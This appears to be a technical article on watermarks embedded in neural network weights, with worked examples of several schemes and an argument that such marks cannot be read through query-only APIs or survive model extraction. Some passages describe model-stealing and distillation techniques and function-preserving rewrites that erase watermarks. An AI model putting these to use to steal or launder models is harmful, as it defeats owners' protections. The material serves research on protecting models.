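# Watermarks in model weights, and why they fail when a stolen model can only be queried

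## Model theft, kinds of access, and the claim to be tested

A parameter watermark is a secret pattern that a neural network's owner writes into its weights. If the owner gets hold of a suspect copy, they can read the pattern back and show where the copy came from. Uchida and colleagues published the first such scheme in 2017, and researchers have proposed many since. The standard objection is that thieves seldom hand over weights. A thief can put the stolen model behind an online service that returns only answers, or can train a new model on the original's answers without ever accessing the original's weights.

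Weights are the numbers that training adjusts. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study of how to protect advanced models from theft, describes them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core intelligence. A typical network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through a fixed curve, and repeats this layer after layer. The result is a function, a rule that assigns an output to every input. The weights fix the function, but the function does not fix the weights. Take a tiny network with one input x, two hidden units and the output

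a₁·σ(w₁x) + a₂·σ(w₂x),

where σ is the fixed curve. Exchange w₁ with w₂ and a₁ with a₂, and the weight file changes while every output stays the same. This is a function-preserving rewrite. Somebody who holds both files can see the difference; somebody who can only send in values of x cannot.

Most customers of commercial models are in that last position. They send an input over the internet through an API (application programming interface) and receive an answer, while the weights stay on the provider's server. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this *query access* and defines it in its security glossary as the capability to issue queries to a trained model and obtain predictions or generations.

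### Copied weights and model extraction

A thief who takes the weight file has the model itself. *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* (Boenisch, 2020) lists malicious insiders, attacks on the server that hosts the model, and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from physical traces such as timing or power use. Often the thief can copy the parameters without breaking in. *Towards Robust Model Watermark via Reducing Parametric Vulnerability* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2023) points to developers who publish weights for non-commercial use only, and to marketplaces where people buy and sell trained models. The thief may also alter the file afterwards. The threat model of *VertMark* (2026), a watermarking scheme for specialised language models, includes pruning (deleting weights), quantization (storing them at lower precision) and fine-tuning (training the model a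 little further).

Model extraction needs no file. In Boenisch's account the attacker gathers unlabelled inputs that resemble the target's training data, sends them to the target's API, records the answers, and trains a new model on the pairs. For a service that returns vectors of numbers, Shetty (2025), in *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models*, writes the quantity that the thief wants to make small as

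L = (1/|D|) · Σ d(V(s), A(s)), summed over the texts s in D.

Here D is the thief's collection of texts, V(s) is the answer of the owner's model, A(s) is the answer of the new model, and d measures the distance between the two answers. The owner's weights influence L only through the answers V(s), and the extracted model may have a different size and architecture.

Boenisch also cites a distinction from Jagielski and colleagues. Fidelity extraction aims to reproduce the owner's model closely, including its errors, while task accuracy extraction aims only for a model that does roughly the same job. The distinction could matter a good deal for a watermark made of planted errors, since a thief who is after task accuracy has no reason to want those errors.

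Extraction can be cheap. Shetty cites a small competitive model that Taori and colleagues built for under $600 in 2023 by imitating GPT-3. The usual technique for language models is distillation, or training one model to imitate another's outputs, which developers also use legitimately. In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) call distillation through APIs a major threat to models that reason in writing before they answer. Providers have responded by withholding the written reasoning. According to the work that Chang and colleagues review, this does not prevent distillation, because attackers can recover hidden reasoning at scale from the encrypted blocks that some services return, or expand answers and short summaries into synthetic reasoning that is nearly as useful for training.

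Boenisch uses "model stealing" for theft by any route, whereas Shetty uses it as a synonym for extraction. This difference makes it easy to mistakenly apply a result about copied files to extracted models, or the reverse.

### What the owner can examine

"White-box" and "black-box" describe how much of a model a person can see. The literature uses the terms both for the thief's view of the owner's model and for the owner's view of the suspect model. The owner's view is the one that matters for proof. *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (2022) explicitly takes this view, with the parameters known in the white-box setting and hidden behind an API in the black-box setting. *SEAL* (2025), a watermarking scheme for language models, gives the white-box example of an owner who finds a leaked checkpoint (a saved weight file) online. That owner can inspect both the weights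 and the activations, which are the intermediate values the network computes while producing an answer. White-box verification therefore needs the suspect model's weights or activations, while black-box verification uses only its answers to queries.

How a thief obtains a model does not determine what access the owner has to the stolen copy. *VertMark* notes that a thief with copied weights can inspect and edit every parameter, but once the thief runs the model as an API service, the owner can only send queries. There are four combinations of theft route and owner access.

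| How the thief got the model | What the owner can examine | Could a parameter watermark work? |
|---|---|---|
| Copied weights | Weights (white-box) | Yes, if the mark survives whatever the thief did to the file |
| Copied weights | Answers only (black-box) | The mark may be intact, but the owner has no direct way to read it |
| Model extraction | Weights (white-box) | Only if training on the owner's answers somehow reproduced the mark |
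| Model extraction | Answers only (black-box) | Only if the mark both passed to the new model and shows in its answers |

Black-box access also comes in degrees. An API may return only a label, a text, a vector, or a text along with the probabilities of the most likely next tokens (the word fragments that language models generate). *Echoes within the Reasoning* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a black-box test for language models that depends on those probabilities, and its threat model excludes services that return only text. A black-box method may therefore be useless against a particular suspect model if the API doesn't return the output the method needs.

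### Where the owner reads the mark

The most useful way to sort watermarks is by the place where the owner looks for them.

Some watermarks are embedded in a model's weights. To read one, the owner opens the weights file and applies a secret key to certain parameters, which gives a string of bits. Uchida's scheme is the standard example.

Other watermarks sit in the hidden activations. To read one, the owner feeds chosen inputs to the suspect model and records its activations. Rouhani and colleagues tied bits to the statistical distribution of activations in selected layers. *MeMark* (2026) does something similar for spiking neural networks, whose artificial neurons build up a charge and fire; the owner reads the mark from that charge. An ordinary API returns no activations, so reading these marks directly requires white-box access, even though the owner never looks for a pattern in the weights.

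An owner who can only query a suspect model has to look for marks in its answers. The older kind of mark uses a trigger set, a collection of secret inputs that the owner has trained the model to answer in a chosen, unusual way. Gan and colleagues train an image classifier to label any picture stamped with the word "TEST" as an airplane. The owner then sends stamped pictures to the suspect model and counts how many it labels as airplanes. A newer kind leaves the model unchanged and marks its answers as the service produces them, for example by making the choice of each token depend on a secret key. Chang and colleagues report that Anthropic embeds such watermarks in text from Claude models released since August 2026.

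A watermark can be written in one place and read in another. A trained response to a trigger is stored in the weights, like everything else a model has learned, but the owner can read it from the model's answers without the weight file. *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* starts from a trigger set and writes no information directly into the parameters, but its guaranteed form of verification requires access to them. "White-box watermark" is therefore a wider category than "parameter watermark". Fingerprinting, a related technique, inserts nothing and identifies a model by features it already has, such as the exact position of its decision boundaries.

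Whatever its kind, a watermark has to meet several requirements. Boenisch collects eight from the literature, of which these five matter most here:

- Fidelity: the marked model does its original job about as well as it would without the mark.
- Robustness: the mark survives attempts to remove it.
- Integrity: the test produces as few false positives as possible, so that it does not accuse honest developers of similar models.
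- Capacity: the mark can hold enough information, for example the owner's digital signature.
- Secrecy: outsiders cannot detect that the mark is there.

These requirements conflict. Boenisch gives the extreme case of a test that declares every model stolen. Such a test never misses a stolen model, but it is worthless as evidence. Integrity is the requirement to keep in mind when someone proposes loosening a test to catch extracted models as well.

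### The claim and its citations

Peng, Yi and colleagues (2023) concisely state the objection to parameter watermarks in *Are You Copying My Model?*, a paper about protecting embedding services against extraction. An embedding service takes a text and returns an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents the text's meaning, which customers use in their own classifiers or search tools. The paper describes earlier parameter-based methods as implanting specific noise on a model's parameters for later white-box verification. It calls these methods "unsuitable for black-box access of stealer's models" and adds that the watermarks "cannot be transferred to stealer's models through model extraction attacks".

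Either of these claims could be true without the other. The access claim concerns what an owner can learn by querying, and it applies even when the thief runs an exact copy of the marked file. The transfer claim concerns what a new model inherits from the answers it trains on, and it would still matter if a court ordered the suspect to hand over every weight. Peng and colleagues support the access claim by observing that people who steal embedding models release an API and not the parameters. They offer no experiment for the transfer claim. They compare their method with an unmarked service and another trigger-based method, but not with any parameter watermark.

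Neither idea was new in 2023. *Robust Watermarking of Neural Network with Exponential Weighting* (2019) had already named the need for white-box access as a limitation of Uchida's scheme. Boenisch had made a more careful claim about transfer, writing of watermarks in general that extraction does not necessarily carry the whole mark over to the new model. Unlike "cannot", this wording allows for a weakened mark that an owner could still detect.

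Later authors mostly repeat the stronger version, or the part of it they need. *MEA-Defender* (2024), which presents a watermark meant to survive extraction, makes both claims and says the mark fails to transfer because the extracted model has different parameters or a different architecture, so the owner's reading procedure finds nothing. It also mentions a partial exception, a method that builds unusual visual styles into a model's training and then uses a separate classifier to look for their traces in a suspect's parameters. Its designers meant it for extracted models, but it still needs the suspect's weights. The survey *Watermarking Techniques for Large Language Models* (2024) restricts parameter watermarks to white-box use, and Lu and colleagues say that this requirement significantly limits such marks when a model is deployed behind an API. *MeMark* excludes freshly trained students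 from its ownership claim, after an experiment in which its activation mark did not pass to one.

Shetty's December 2025 thesis on embedding services comes closest to the 2023 wording. It also describes implanting specific noise in model parameters for later white-box verification, and it gives the same two examples as Peng and colleagues, Li et al. (2020) and Lim et al. (2022), but neither fits that description.

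The abstract of *Protecting the intellectual property of deep neural networks with watermarking* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) describes work on black-box watermarking, in which the owner can verify ownership only by sending special trigger queries to a remote suspect model. A rival who learns the triggers could forge new ones to claim the model. To prevent this, Li, Zhong and colleagues generate the trigger images with frequency-domain watermarking, an image-protection technique that hides a mark in the wave components of a picture. Their test was built for query-only access, which it cannot handle according to the 2023 claim.

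The other example is a closer call. Lim, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Protect, Show, Attend and Tell*, which the later papers cite under the date 2022, protect a model that writes captions for images. It produces each caption word by word with a recurrent network, a network that carries a hidden state (a list of numbers serving as its memory) from one word to the next. The owner chooses a signature of bits gᵢ, each +1 or −1, and adds a penalty to the training objective:

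Σ max(γ − hᵢgᵢ, 0), summed over the positions i of the hidden state.

Here hᵢ is the value at position i, and γ is a small positive margin. With γ = 0.1 and gᵢ = −1, a hidden value of 0.3 costs 0.4, while a value of −0.3 costs nothing. Training therefore pushes each value towards the sign that the signature prescribes. To check the signature, the owner runs an image through the suspect and reads off the signs, which does take white-box access. But Lim and colleagues state that the signature is in the hidden state and not in the weights, and they give a reason: a thief could permute a network's channels, which changes a signature in the weights and leaves the output alone. (The reason is weaker than it looks. The swap in the tiny network above reorders the hidden values along with the weights.)

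They also provide a test for owners who can only query the suspect model. They train the model on altered images, such as ones with a red patch, paired with a fixed caption that identifies them as trigger images. The owner sends these images to the suspect's API and checks whether it returns the caption.

So Peng and colleagues illustrate the claim with one method that never needed the weights and another that reads activations but also has a trigger test. Shetty lists Lim et al. under activation marks, then cites them for a parameter-based method in the same paragraph. The mistake does not refute the claim, because the category the claim describes is real. *Box-Free Model Watermarks Are Prone to Black-Box Removal Attacks* (2024) mentions a better example, in which a different Li and colleagues adapted an image-watermarking technique called spread-transform dither modulation to white-box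 model watermarks. The best example is the scheme of Uchida and colleagues, which Peng and colleagues name in their introduction. It adds a term to the training objective that pushes a secret transformation of the weights towards a chosen vector. The access claim and the transfer claim have to be tested on marks of that kind.

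## How a mark is written into weights and read back

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, designed their mark for models that people share openly. Developers were already downloading trained networks from public collections, and the authors thought that platforms for sharing models might develop as they had for video. An owner who suspected a model on such a platform could download it and inspect its weights, so it made sense to put the mark there.

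### Reading the bits

The owner first picks a layer. In the experiments this was a convolutional layer, which slides small grids of weights (filters) across an image or across the output of the previous layer. It had 64 filters, each 3 weights wide, 3 high and 64 deep. The owner averages the filters position by position,

w̄ᵢⱼₖ = (1/L) · Σ Wᵢⱼₖₗ, summed over the L filters,

and lays the 3 × 3 × 64 averages end to end as a vector w with 576 entries.

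The averaging protects the mark if a thief reorders the filters in the marked layer. The thief can swap two filters, make the matching swap in the next layer, and leave every output unchanged, as with the two hidden units of the tiny network described earlier. An average doesn't depend on order, so w stays the same. The averaging doesn't protect against swapping filters in the previous layer, because the depth positions of the marked layer then have to change places to match, which reorders the entries of w.

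The secret key is a matrix X with one row for each bit of the mark and one column for each entry of w. To read bit j, the owner multiplies row j by w, entry by entry, and adds up the products:

pⱼ = Σ Xⱼᵢwᵢ, summed over the entries i of w.

If this projection is zero or more, the bit is 1. Otherwise it is 0.

Suppose w has only four entries, (0.2, −0.1, 0.4, 0.3), and the key row is (1, 0.5, −1, 0.2). The projection is 0.2 − 0.05 − 0.4 + 0.06 = −0.19, so the bit is 0. A different key row would give another projection of the same four numbers, so one vector can carry many bits. Someone without the key doesn't know which sums to compute.

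The owner never runs the network during any of this. *Digital Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks* (Nagai, Uchida and colleagues, 2018), the inventors' extended version of the 2017 paper, acknowledges that the scheme therefore cannot detect abuse when somebody runs a marked model on a server and lets clients only query it.

### Writing the bits

An ordinary network would give random bits under this procedure. To get the right ones, the owner adds a term to the quantity that training minimises:

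E(w) = E₀(w) + λ·E_R(w).

E₀ is the usual training loss, which measures how badly the network does its job, and λ sets how much weight the mark receives (0.01 in the experiments). The added term is a cross-entropy, the standard penalty for wrong yes-or-no predictions:

E_R(w) = −Σ [bⱼ log yⱼ + (1 − bⱼ) log(1 − yⱼ)], summed over the bits j.

Here bⱼ is the bit the owner wants, and yⱼ = 1/(1 + e^(−pⱼ)) maps the projection pⱼ to a value between 0 and 1. A large positive projection gives a yⱼ near 1, which adds almost nothing to the penalty if bⱼ is 1 and a lot if bⱼ is 0.

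Say the owner wants the bit in the example to be 1. The projection of −0.19 gives y = 0.453. Training moves w in the direction that lowers the penalty fastest, which for a single bit means adding a multiple of the key row:

new w = w + (step size) · (b − y) · (key row).

With a step size of 0.5, the multiple is 0.5 × 0.547, or about 0.274. The new w is roughly (0.474, 0.037, 0.126, 0.355), and its projection on the key row is about 0.44, so the bit now reads 1.

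In a real network the same thing happens for all the bits together, in small steps, while E₀ pulls the weights towards good answers. Because w is an average, the pull from the mark spreads evenly over all 64 filters. Uchida and colleagues explain that the two pulls rarely conflict because a deep network has far more weights than its task requires, so training can end at many different settings that perform about equally well. Each bit only requires w to lie on one side of a plane, and at least one of these settings usually puts w on the correct side of every plane.

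### What the mark costs

The main test used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten categories. Uchida and colleagues trained a wide residual network, a common type of image classifier, with and without a 256-bit mark. The unmarked network misclassified 8.04% of the test pictures and the marked one 7.97%. The difference is seven pictures out of 10,000, which is too small to show that the mark harmed or improved accuracy.

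These figures are for a random key, whose entries all come from a normal distribution (the bell curve). The experiments also included two simpler keys, one tying each bit to a single entry of w and the other to the difference between two entries. Test error rose slightly, to 8.21% and 8.37%, and the penalty E_R stayed more than a hundred times higher than with the random key. The simple keys also left visible traces. With one entry per bit, many of the layer's weights became large, and a histogram of the layer's weights had a peak near 2. The random key spreads each bit thinly over all of w, and the histogram looked ordinary.

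An ordinary-looking histogram of the weights proved to be weak evidence that a mark was hidden. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (Li, Wang and Barni, 2021) reports later work that easily detected Uchida's mark from the statistical distribution of the weights. One response was to train the marked network against a second network, which is trained to tell marked weights from unmarked ones, until the two kinds look alike.

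Uchida and colleagues advise using fewer bits than w has entries, since otherwise there are more requirements than numbers to adjust. In the extended version, however, the layer with 576 entries held 1,024 bits without any reading errors. At 2,048 bits, about 28% were wrong.

Bellafqira and Coatrieux (2022) point out in *DICTION* that writing the mark amounts to training a perceptron, the simplest neural classifier, with the key rows as training examples, the bits as labels, and w as the weights. This explains where the limit falls, because Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that a perceptron with M weights can usually fit random labels on up to about 2M random examples. For 576 entries that gives 1,152, which lies between the size that worked and the size that failed. The original advice is still prudent, because at 1,024 bits the penalty per bit was about 35 times higher than at 256 bits, which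 means the projections sat closer to zero, where a small change in the weights can flip a bit.

The owner has to write the mark while the network trains. Uchida and colleagues also tried editing a finished network, by looking for weights that stayed close to the originals and gave the right bits:

E(w) = ½·‖w − w₀‖² + λ·E_R(w), where w₀ holds the original values.

At λ = 1, about a third of the bits were still wrong. At λ = 10 every bit was correct, but test error rose from 8.04% to 10.57%, and at λ = 100 it reached 13%. The formula has no term for the network's performance on its task, so nothing stops the edit from damaging that performance. Peng and colleagues describe parameter watermarks as specific noise implanted on a model's parameters, which is closer to this failed shortcut than to the method Uchida and colleagues recommend.

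An owner with a finished network can instead resume training with the extra term switched on. This worked about as well as starting from scratch. Test error was 7.70% with the mark and 7.66% after the same further training without it.

The authors also tried a variant they call "distill-to-embed", meant to let a platform mark a model on the owner's behalf when the platform has no labelled data. They took a trained, unmarked network and continued training it with the mark term added, using its own earlier predictions in place of the true labels. Test error was 7.75%, against 7.86% without the mark. The variant's name, and the abstract's statement that the framework can embed a mark during distilling, refer to writing a new mark in this way. The experiment did not test whether an existing mark passes from a teacher to a student trained without the mark term. When Nagai and colleagues tested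 that, the mark was gone.

### Other ways to store bits in weights

Bellafqira and Coatrieux describe all white-box marks with one formula:

b = Proj(Ext(M, K₁), K₂).

Ext uses a secret key K₁ to extract numbers from the model M, and Proj uses a second key K₂ to turn those numbers into bits. In Uchida's scheme, Ext selects a layer and averages its filters, and Proj multiplies the result by X and applies the threshold. The alternatives change one of these two steps.

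Three of the methods for writing a mark into weights were first proposed as ways to steal data. In *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (2017), Song and colleagues described a scenario in which a supplier of training software wants a customer's private data. The supplier can't communicate with the software while it runs but will see the finished model, so the software hides the data in the model's weights. In *Effectiveness of Distillation Attack and Countermeasure on Neural Network Watermarking* (2019), Yang, Dang and Chang list the same methods as ways to embed a watermark.

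The crudest method overwrites the least significant bits of each weight after training. Computers often store a weight as 32 binary digits, or bits, and the last ones hardly affect the result. A face classifier with 880,000 weights held 17.6 million hidden bits this way, and its accuracy fell by only 0.14 percentage points. Editing a finished network works here because each edit is tiny. The message was read back without error because the software had written the bits directly into the weights. However, anyone who rounds the weights erases the message.

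Signs are sturdier. A positive weight stands for 1 and a negative weight for 0, and training includes the penalty

P = (λ/n) · Σ max(0, −wᵢsᵢ), summed over the n weights,

where sᵢ is +1 or −1 according to the wanted bit. The captioning model of Lim and colleagues uses nearly the same penalty, but on hidden activations. Some signs stay wrong after training, and correcting more of them costs accuracy. Song and colleagues hid grey-scale pictures in a CIFAR-10 classifier and measured how far the recovered pixels were from the originals on a scale of 0 to 255. With a weak penalty the average error was 36 and accuracy did not suffer. With a strong one the error fell to 3.5, and the classifier lost 0.58 percentage points of accuracy.

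The third method makes the list of weights correlate with a secret list of numbers. It held eight times as many pictures as the signs did, because a weight can stand for a whole pixel instead of one of its eight bits. But the pictures came out worse, with an average pixel error of about 30 on CIFAR-10 even with a penalty that lowered accuracy by 1.8 points.

Song and colleagues state that none of these methods helps an attacker who can only query the model. For that case, they added synthetic inputs to the training data, with labels that encoded the secret, and later recovered it by sending the same inputs to the finished model. This is in effect a trigger set, which people protecting models also use when they can't read the weights.

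The survey by Li and colleagues describes a method by Tartaglione and colleagues that, unusually, sets the mark before training. The owner secretly selects some weights and gives them secret values. Training keeps these weights fixed and adjusts the rest of the network to work with them. Another rule makes the network's performance very sensitive to changes in the chosen weights, so anyone who later fine-tunes the model has a reason to change them very little. In the experiments, the mark took up 0.4% of the weights. It carries no message, so the owner can only check whether it is present.

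#### Dither modulation

Li, Tondi and Barni (2020), in *Spread-Transform Dither Modulation Watermarking of Deep Neural Network*, keep Uchida's vector w and random key but change how a projection becomes a bit. In Uchida's scheme everything below zero means 0 and everything above means 1. A projection that starts at −5.19 has to travel more than five units to carry a 1. Dither modulation divides the number line into alternating narrow stripes. For a chosen spacing Δ, the values

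…, −Δ, 0, Δ, 2Δ, … stand for 0, and …, −Δ/2, Δ/2, 3Δ/2, … stand for 1.

The owner reads the bit that belongs to the value nearest the projection. A suitable value always lies within Δ/2 of where a projection starts. With Δ = 1, the projection at −5.19 needs to move only to −5.5.

Training needs a smooth curve to follow, so the authors replace the sharp-edged stripes with a wave that rises and falls between 0 and 1. The rest of the loss has the same form as before. The survey gives the largest marks that each method stored without reading errors in the three layers tested:

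| Entries in w | Uchida's threshold | Dither modulation |
|---|---|---|
| 576 | 1,024 bits | 1,200 bits |
| 1,152 | 2,048 bits | 2,400 bits |
| 2,304 | 4,096 bits | 4,800 bits |

The figures for dither modulation are all slightly above twice the number of entries, which is roughly the limit for a perceptron. They can exceed that limit because a striped reader is no longer a perceptron. However, narrow stripes also mean that a smaller disturbance can push a projection across a boundary.

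#### A different mark for each customer

An owner who licenses a model to many customers may want to know which of them leaked it. Chen, Rohani and Koushanfar (2018), in *DeepMarks*, give every customer a copy with its own code. They call this fingerprinting, although unlike the fingerprinting that relies on a model's existing features, it does insert something. The training loss for customer j is

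L = L₀ + γ · MSE(fⱼ − Xw),

where L₀ is the usual loss, w is again an average over filters, X is a secret matrix, and MSE is the mean squared difference. Training pulls the whole vector of projections towards a target fⱼ that encodes the customer's code, while Uchida's loss only pushes each projection to the correct side of zero.

The customers might conspire. If several of them average their copies, they blur the individual codes. Chen and colleagues therefore use codes from combinatorial design theory, chosen so that any small group leaves a unique trace. In their example, customer 6 has the code 1100110 and customer 7 has 1110001. The owner stores each 1 as +1 and each 0 as −1. Averaging the two models gives

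(1, 1, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0),

because positions where the codes disagree cancel out. The owner counts only values near +1 as ones and gets 1100000. These are exactly the positions where both codes have a 1, and no other group in that codebook produces the same pattern.

In a larger test with 31 customers, the owner identified every group of up to five conspirators and accused no innocent customers. With larger groups the detection rate fell, eventually to about 19%. The marks did not reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10, which was 91.85% before embedding and 92.03% after. A copy given the same extra training without a mark reached 91.99%, so most of the small improvement comes from the training.

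#### Bits in the activations

*DeepSigns*, by Rouhani, Chen and Koushanfar, puts the mark in the hidden activations instead of the weights. The owner secretly chooses one or more categories and some training pictures from them, about 1% of the training data. For each picture, a hidden layer produces a list of activations. The owner averages the lists for each chosen category and, as in Uchida's scheme, multiplies the result by a secret random matrix and applies a threshold.

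Writing the mark adds two terms to the loss. The first pulls the activations of a chosen category close to their average and pushes the averages of different categories apart. The second is the cross-entropy that Uchida and colleagues use, applied to these averages instead of averaged filters.

In published results, marks in weights have held more bits than marks in activations. Uchida's method, which marks weights, stored over a thousand bits in a single layer of a wide residual network. DeepSigns, which marks activations, stored up to 128 bits in two CIFAR-10 networks, one of them a wide residual network, and up to 64 in a network for handwritten digits. Rouhani and colleagues nonetheless argue that marks in fixed weights have a bounded capacity and that activations offer more flexibility.

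The paper's method for reading the hidden-layer mark assumes that the owner can send the secret pictures to a remote service and get back the corresponding activations. An ordinary API does not return activations, so the paper also provides a second mark, made of trigger inputs with chosen labels, which the owner can read from the model's answers alone.

### Schemes for large language models

Most of these experiments used image classifiers that are tiny by current standards. Large language models have billions of weights, and an owner may not want to resume training just to add a mark. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) presents a scheme that needs no retraining or fine-tuning. Uchida's averaging neutralises one particular rewrite of the weights, while this scheme starts from invariants, quantities that stay the same under certain rewrites. For example,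 if a thief transforms one matrix and applies the opposite transformation to another, both matrices change but their product does not. The scheme computes a condition number from such an invariant. This number compares how strongly a matrix stretches vectors in different directions, and the scheme uses it to obtain a stable value for the watermark. As with DeepMarks, each user gets a separate key, so the owner can trace a leak.

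*SEAL* is closer to DeepSigns. The owner feeds anchor texts to the suspect model and compares the resulting hidden states with secret bit vectors, using cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction.

Quantized models need a different technique. A weight stored in four bits can take only sixteen values, so it has no spare digits in which to hide a mark, and training can't change it by less than a whole step. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) points to EmMark, which Zhang and Koushanfar designed for quantized models on embedded devices and which adds the mark after training. Post-training marks are therefore feasible, despite Uchida and colleagues' poor results, but the designer needs some way to keep the edits from harming the model.

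### When a match counts as evidence

Reading a mark from the weights always produces bits, even from a model that was never marked, so the owner has to show that the bits match the signature too closely for chance to explain.

With Uchida's random key, the chance calculation is unusually clean. Take any unrelated model and hold its w fixed. The owner drew the key entries from a distribution that is symmetric around zero, without reference to that model, so each projection is as likely to be positive as negative. Each bit is a fair coin toss, and the tosses are independent because the rows of the key are. For 256 bits,

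expected matches = 256 × ½ = 128, and standard deviation = √(256 × ½ × ½) = 8.

An unmarked network in the 2017 experiments had a bit error rate of 0.531, which means that 120 of 256 bits matched. This is one standard deviation below the average for random bits, so it is consistent with chance.

A 90% match means about 230 matching bits, which is 102 more than expected by chance, or almost 13 standard deviations. The probability that an unrelated model would match that many is below one in 10⁴¹. Even a damaged mark can be persuasive, since the probability of matching 167 bits (65%) by chance is below one in a million. An owner who scans a million public models could still find a false match at that level, so the threshold should rise with the number of models checked.

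The coin-toss argument depends on the random key. Suppose instead that each bit is the sign of one weight, that the signature is all ones, and that 60% of the weights in unrelated models are positive. Those models would match about 154 bits on average, so an innocent developer's model would appear to be more than three standard deviations above the expected 128. A signature with randomly chosen ones and zeros avoids this problem.

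Short marks are weak evidence even when they survive. Two of the networks in the DeepSigns experiments carried only four bits in their hidden layers, and an unrelated model would match all four by chance about one time in sixteen. The 128-bit mark in the third network doesn't have this weakness. *Functional Subspace Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) uses orthogonal keys, which point at right angles to one another, to read a mark of many bits, and treats verification as a formal statistical test with a very low false positive rate.

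None of these probabilities protects against a dishonest accuser. Anyone can download a stranger's model, draw a random key, read the bits, and flip the sign of every key row whose bit doesn't match the accuser's name. Reading the model with the altered key then gives that name without error. The calculation assumes that the owner chose the key independently of the suspect model, so the owner must be able to prove this, for example by depositing a dated cryptographic digest of the key and signature before releasing the model.

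## What theory says about queries and about models trained on answers

An owner who has the model's weights can read Uchida's watermark with one matrix multiplication, but an API returns only the model's answers. A network small enough to check by hand shows why this is a problem.

### Rewrites that no query can detect

The network has one input, x, and two hidden units. Its fixed curve is the ReLU, a very common choice: relu(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The network computes

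f(x) = relu(2x − 2) + 3·relu(x + 1).

Suppose the mark is a single bit. The owner reads it by subtracting the second unit's input weight from the first unit's. A positive result means the bit is 1. Here 2 − 1 = 1, so the bit is 1.

A thief then replaces the second unit with 0.75·relu(4x + 4). Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so

0.75·relu(4x + 4) = 0.75 · 4 · relu(x + 1) = 3·relu(x + 1),

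and every answer stays the same. But the input weights are now 2 and 4, and the bit reads 0. Exchanging the two units flips the bit as well.

| Version | Input weights | Difference | Bit | f(0) | f(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| Second unit rescaled | 2, 4 | −2 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| Units exchanged | 1, 2 | −1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |

No procedure that relies on queries can tell the three versions apart. The owner's first query is the same for all three, because no answers have come back yet. The versions return the same number, so the second query is the same too, and so is every later one. However many queries the owner sends, the record is the same in each case, so the verdict must be the same, and it will be wrong for at least one version. If the service answers partly at random, as language models usually do, the versions give each answer with the same probability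 and the argument still holds. Exact arithmetic and unlimited computing time don't help either.

On a computer, some rewrites change the last digits of an answer because rounding happens at different points. The factor 4 avoids this because computers store these numbers in binary, where multiplying by a power of two changes only the exponent.

A thief can reorder or rescale the hidden units of any ReLU network without changing its outputs. To rescale a unit, the thief multiplies its incoming weights and bias by a positive number λ and divides its outgoing weights by λ. A layer of 64 units has about 10⁸⁹ possible orderings and 64 freely chosen scale factors. Uchida and colleagues average the weights over filters. Reordering the filters doesn't change this average, but if a thief multiplies one filter by 100, that filter dominates it.

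Some rewrites also change the network's size. *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (Yan, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes dummy neurons, which a thief can add without changing any answer. The simplest have outgoing weights of zero, so nothing they compute reaches the next layer. Less conspicuous ones come in groups whose outputs cancel, or replace an existing neuron. In the small network, a thief could split 3·relu(x + 1) into relu(x + 1) + 2·relu(x + 1). The network would then have three input weights, and the owner's rule for subtracting two of them would no longer be well defined.

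Transformers, the networks behind current language models, leave a thief even more room. Their attention heads determine how much each token draws on the others. A head compares tokens through the product of two matrices, Q and the transpose of K. For any invertible matrix P,

(QP)(P⁻¹Kᵀ) = QKᵀ,

so a thief can change both matrices in the file while the product, and with it every answer, stays the same. Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, conclude that queries cannot determine the original matrices. In the largest network they tested, P has 32 rows and 32 columns for each head. That gives the thief 1,024 numbers to choose, where a single ReLU unit offers one, and a second pair of matrices in each head allows the same trick again. A mark in the entries of Q is therefore out of reach for any query. A mark in the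 product QKᵀ may not be, which is one attraction of schemes built on invariants.

### What the owner needs to know

The proof doesn't rule out detecting theft through queries. All three versions in the table are the owner's model, two of them disguised. To prove theft, the owner has to distinguish these versions from models that somebody else trained, but not from one another. An independently trained model is unlikely to compute exactly the same function, so if the suspect's answers agree with the owner's to many decimal places on thousands of unusual inputs, that is evidence of copying. This evidence is a fingerprint, because it comes from the function the model computes and doesn't depend on the mark.

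The ambiguity is a problem when an owner wants to know which customer leaked a model. Suppose the owner gives each customer the same network with its units in a different secret order. This marks the copies with little computation and no loss of accuracy. But all the copies give the same answers, so if one turns up behind an API, no number of queries will identify the customer. With DeepMarks-style marking, the owner trains each copy separately towards a different code, so the copies at least compute slightly different functions.

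A fingerprint also can't show which model was copied from the other, because agreement between two models is symmetric. A watermark with a dated key could establish this if the owner could read the watermark.

### How much of the weights a function fixes

Queries to the small network reveal that its output is 0 up to x = −1, rises with slope 3 until x = 1, and then rises with slope 5. Each unit produces one of these two bends. The unit that switches on at −1 must have the form a·relu(w(x + 1)) with a·w = 3, and the one that switches on at 1 must have a·w = 2. The function therefore determines everything except the order of the units and their scales, and the owner's bit depended only on those two things.

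A different bit could have been read through queries. Suppose the bit is 1 if the unit that switches on further left has the larger product a·w. The products are 3 and 2, so the bit is 1, and it stays 1 under both rewrites. Anyone who knows the rule can recover the bit with about six well-chosen queries.

How far this extends to real networks depends on whether their weights can be changed in ways other than reordering and rescaling without changing the function. Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, studied ReLU networks with at least two inputs, at least two units per hidden layer, and layers that never get wider from input to output. For every such shape, they constructed a network such that any other network of that shape computing the same function must have the same weights up to order and scale, except for a negligible set of degenerate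 networks. The example here has too few inputs or units for their theorem to apply, but it is small enough to work out directly.

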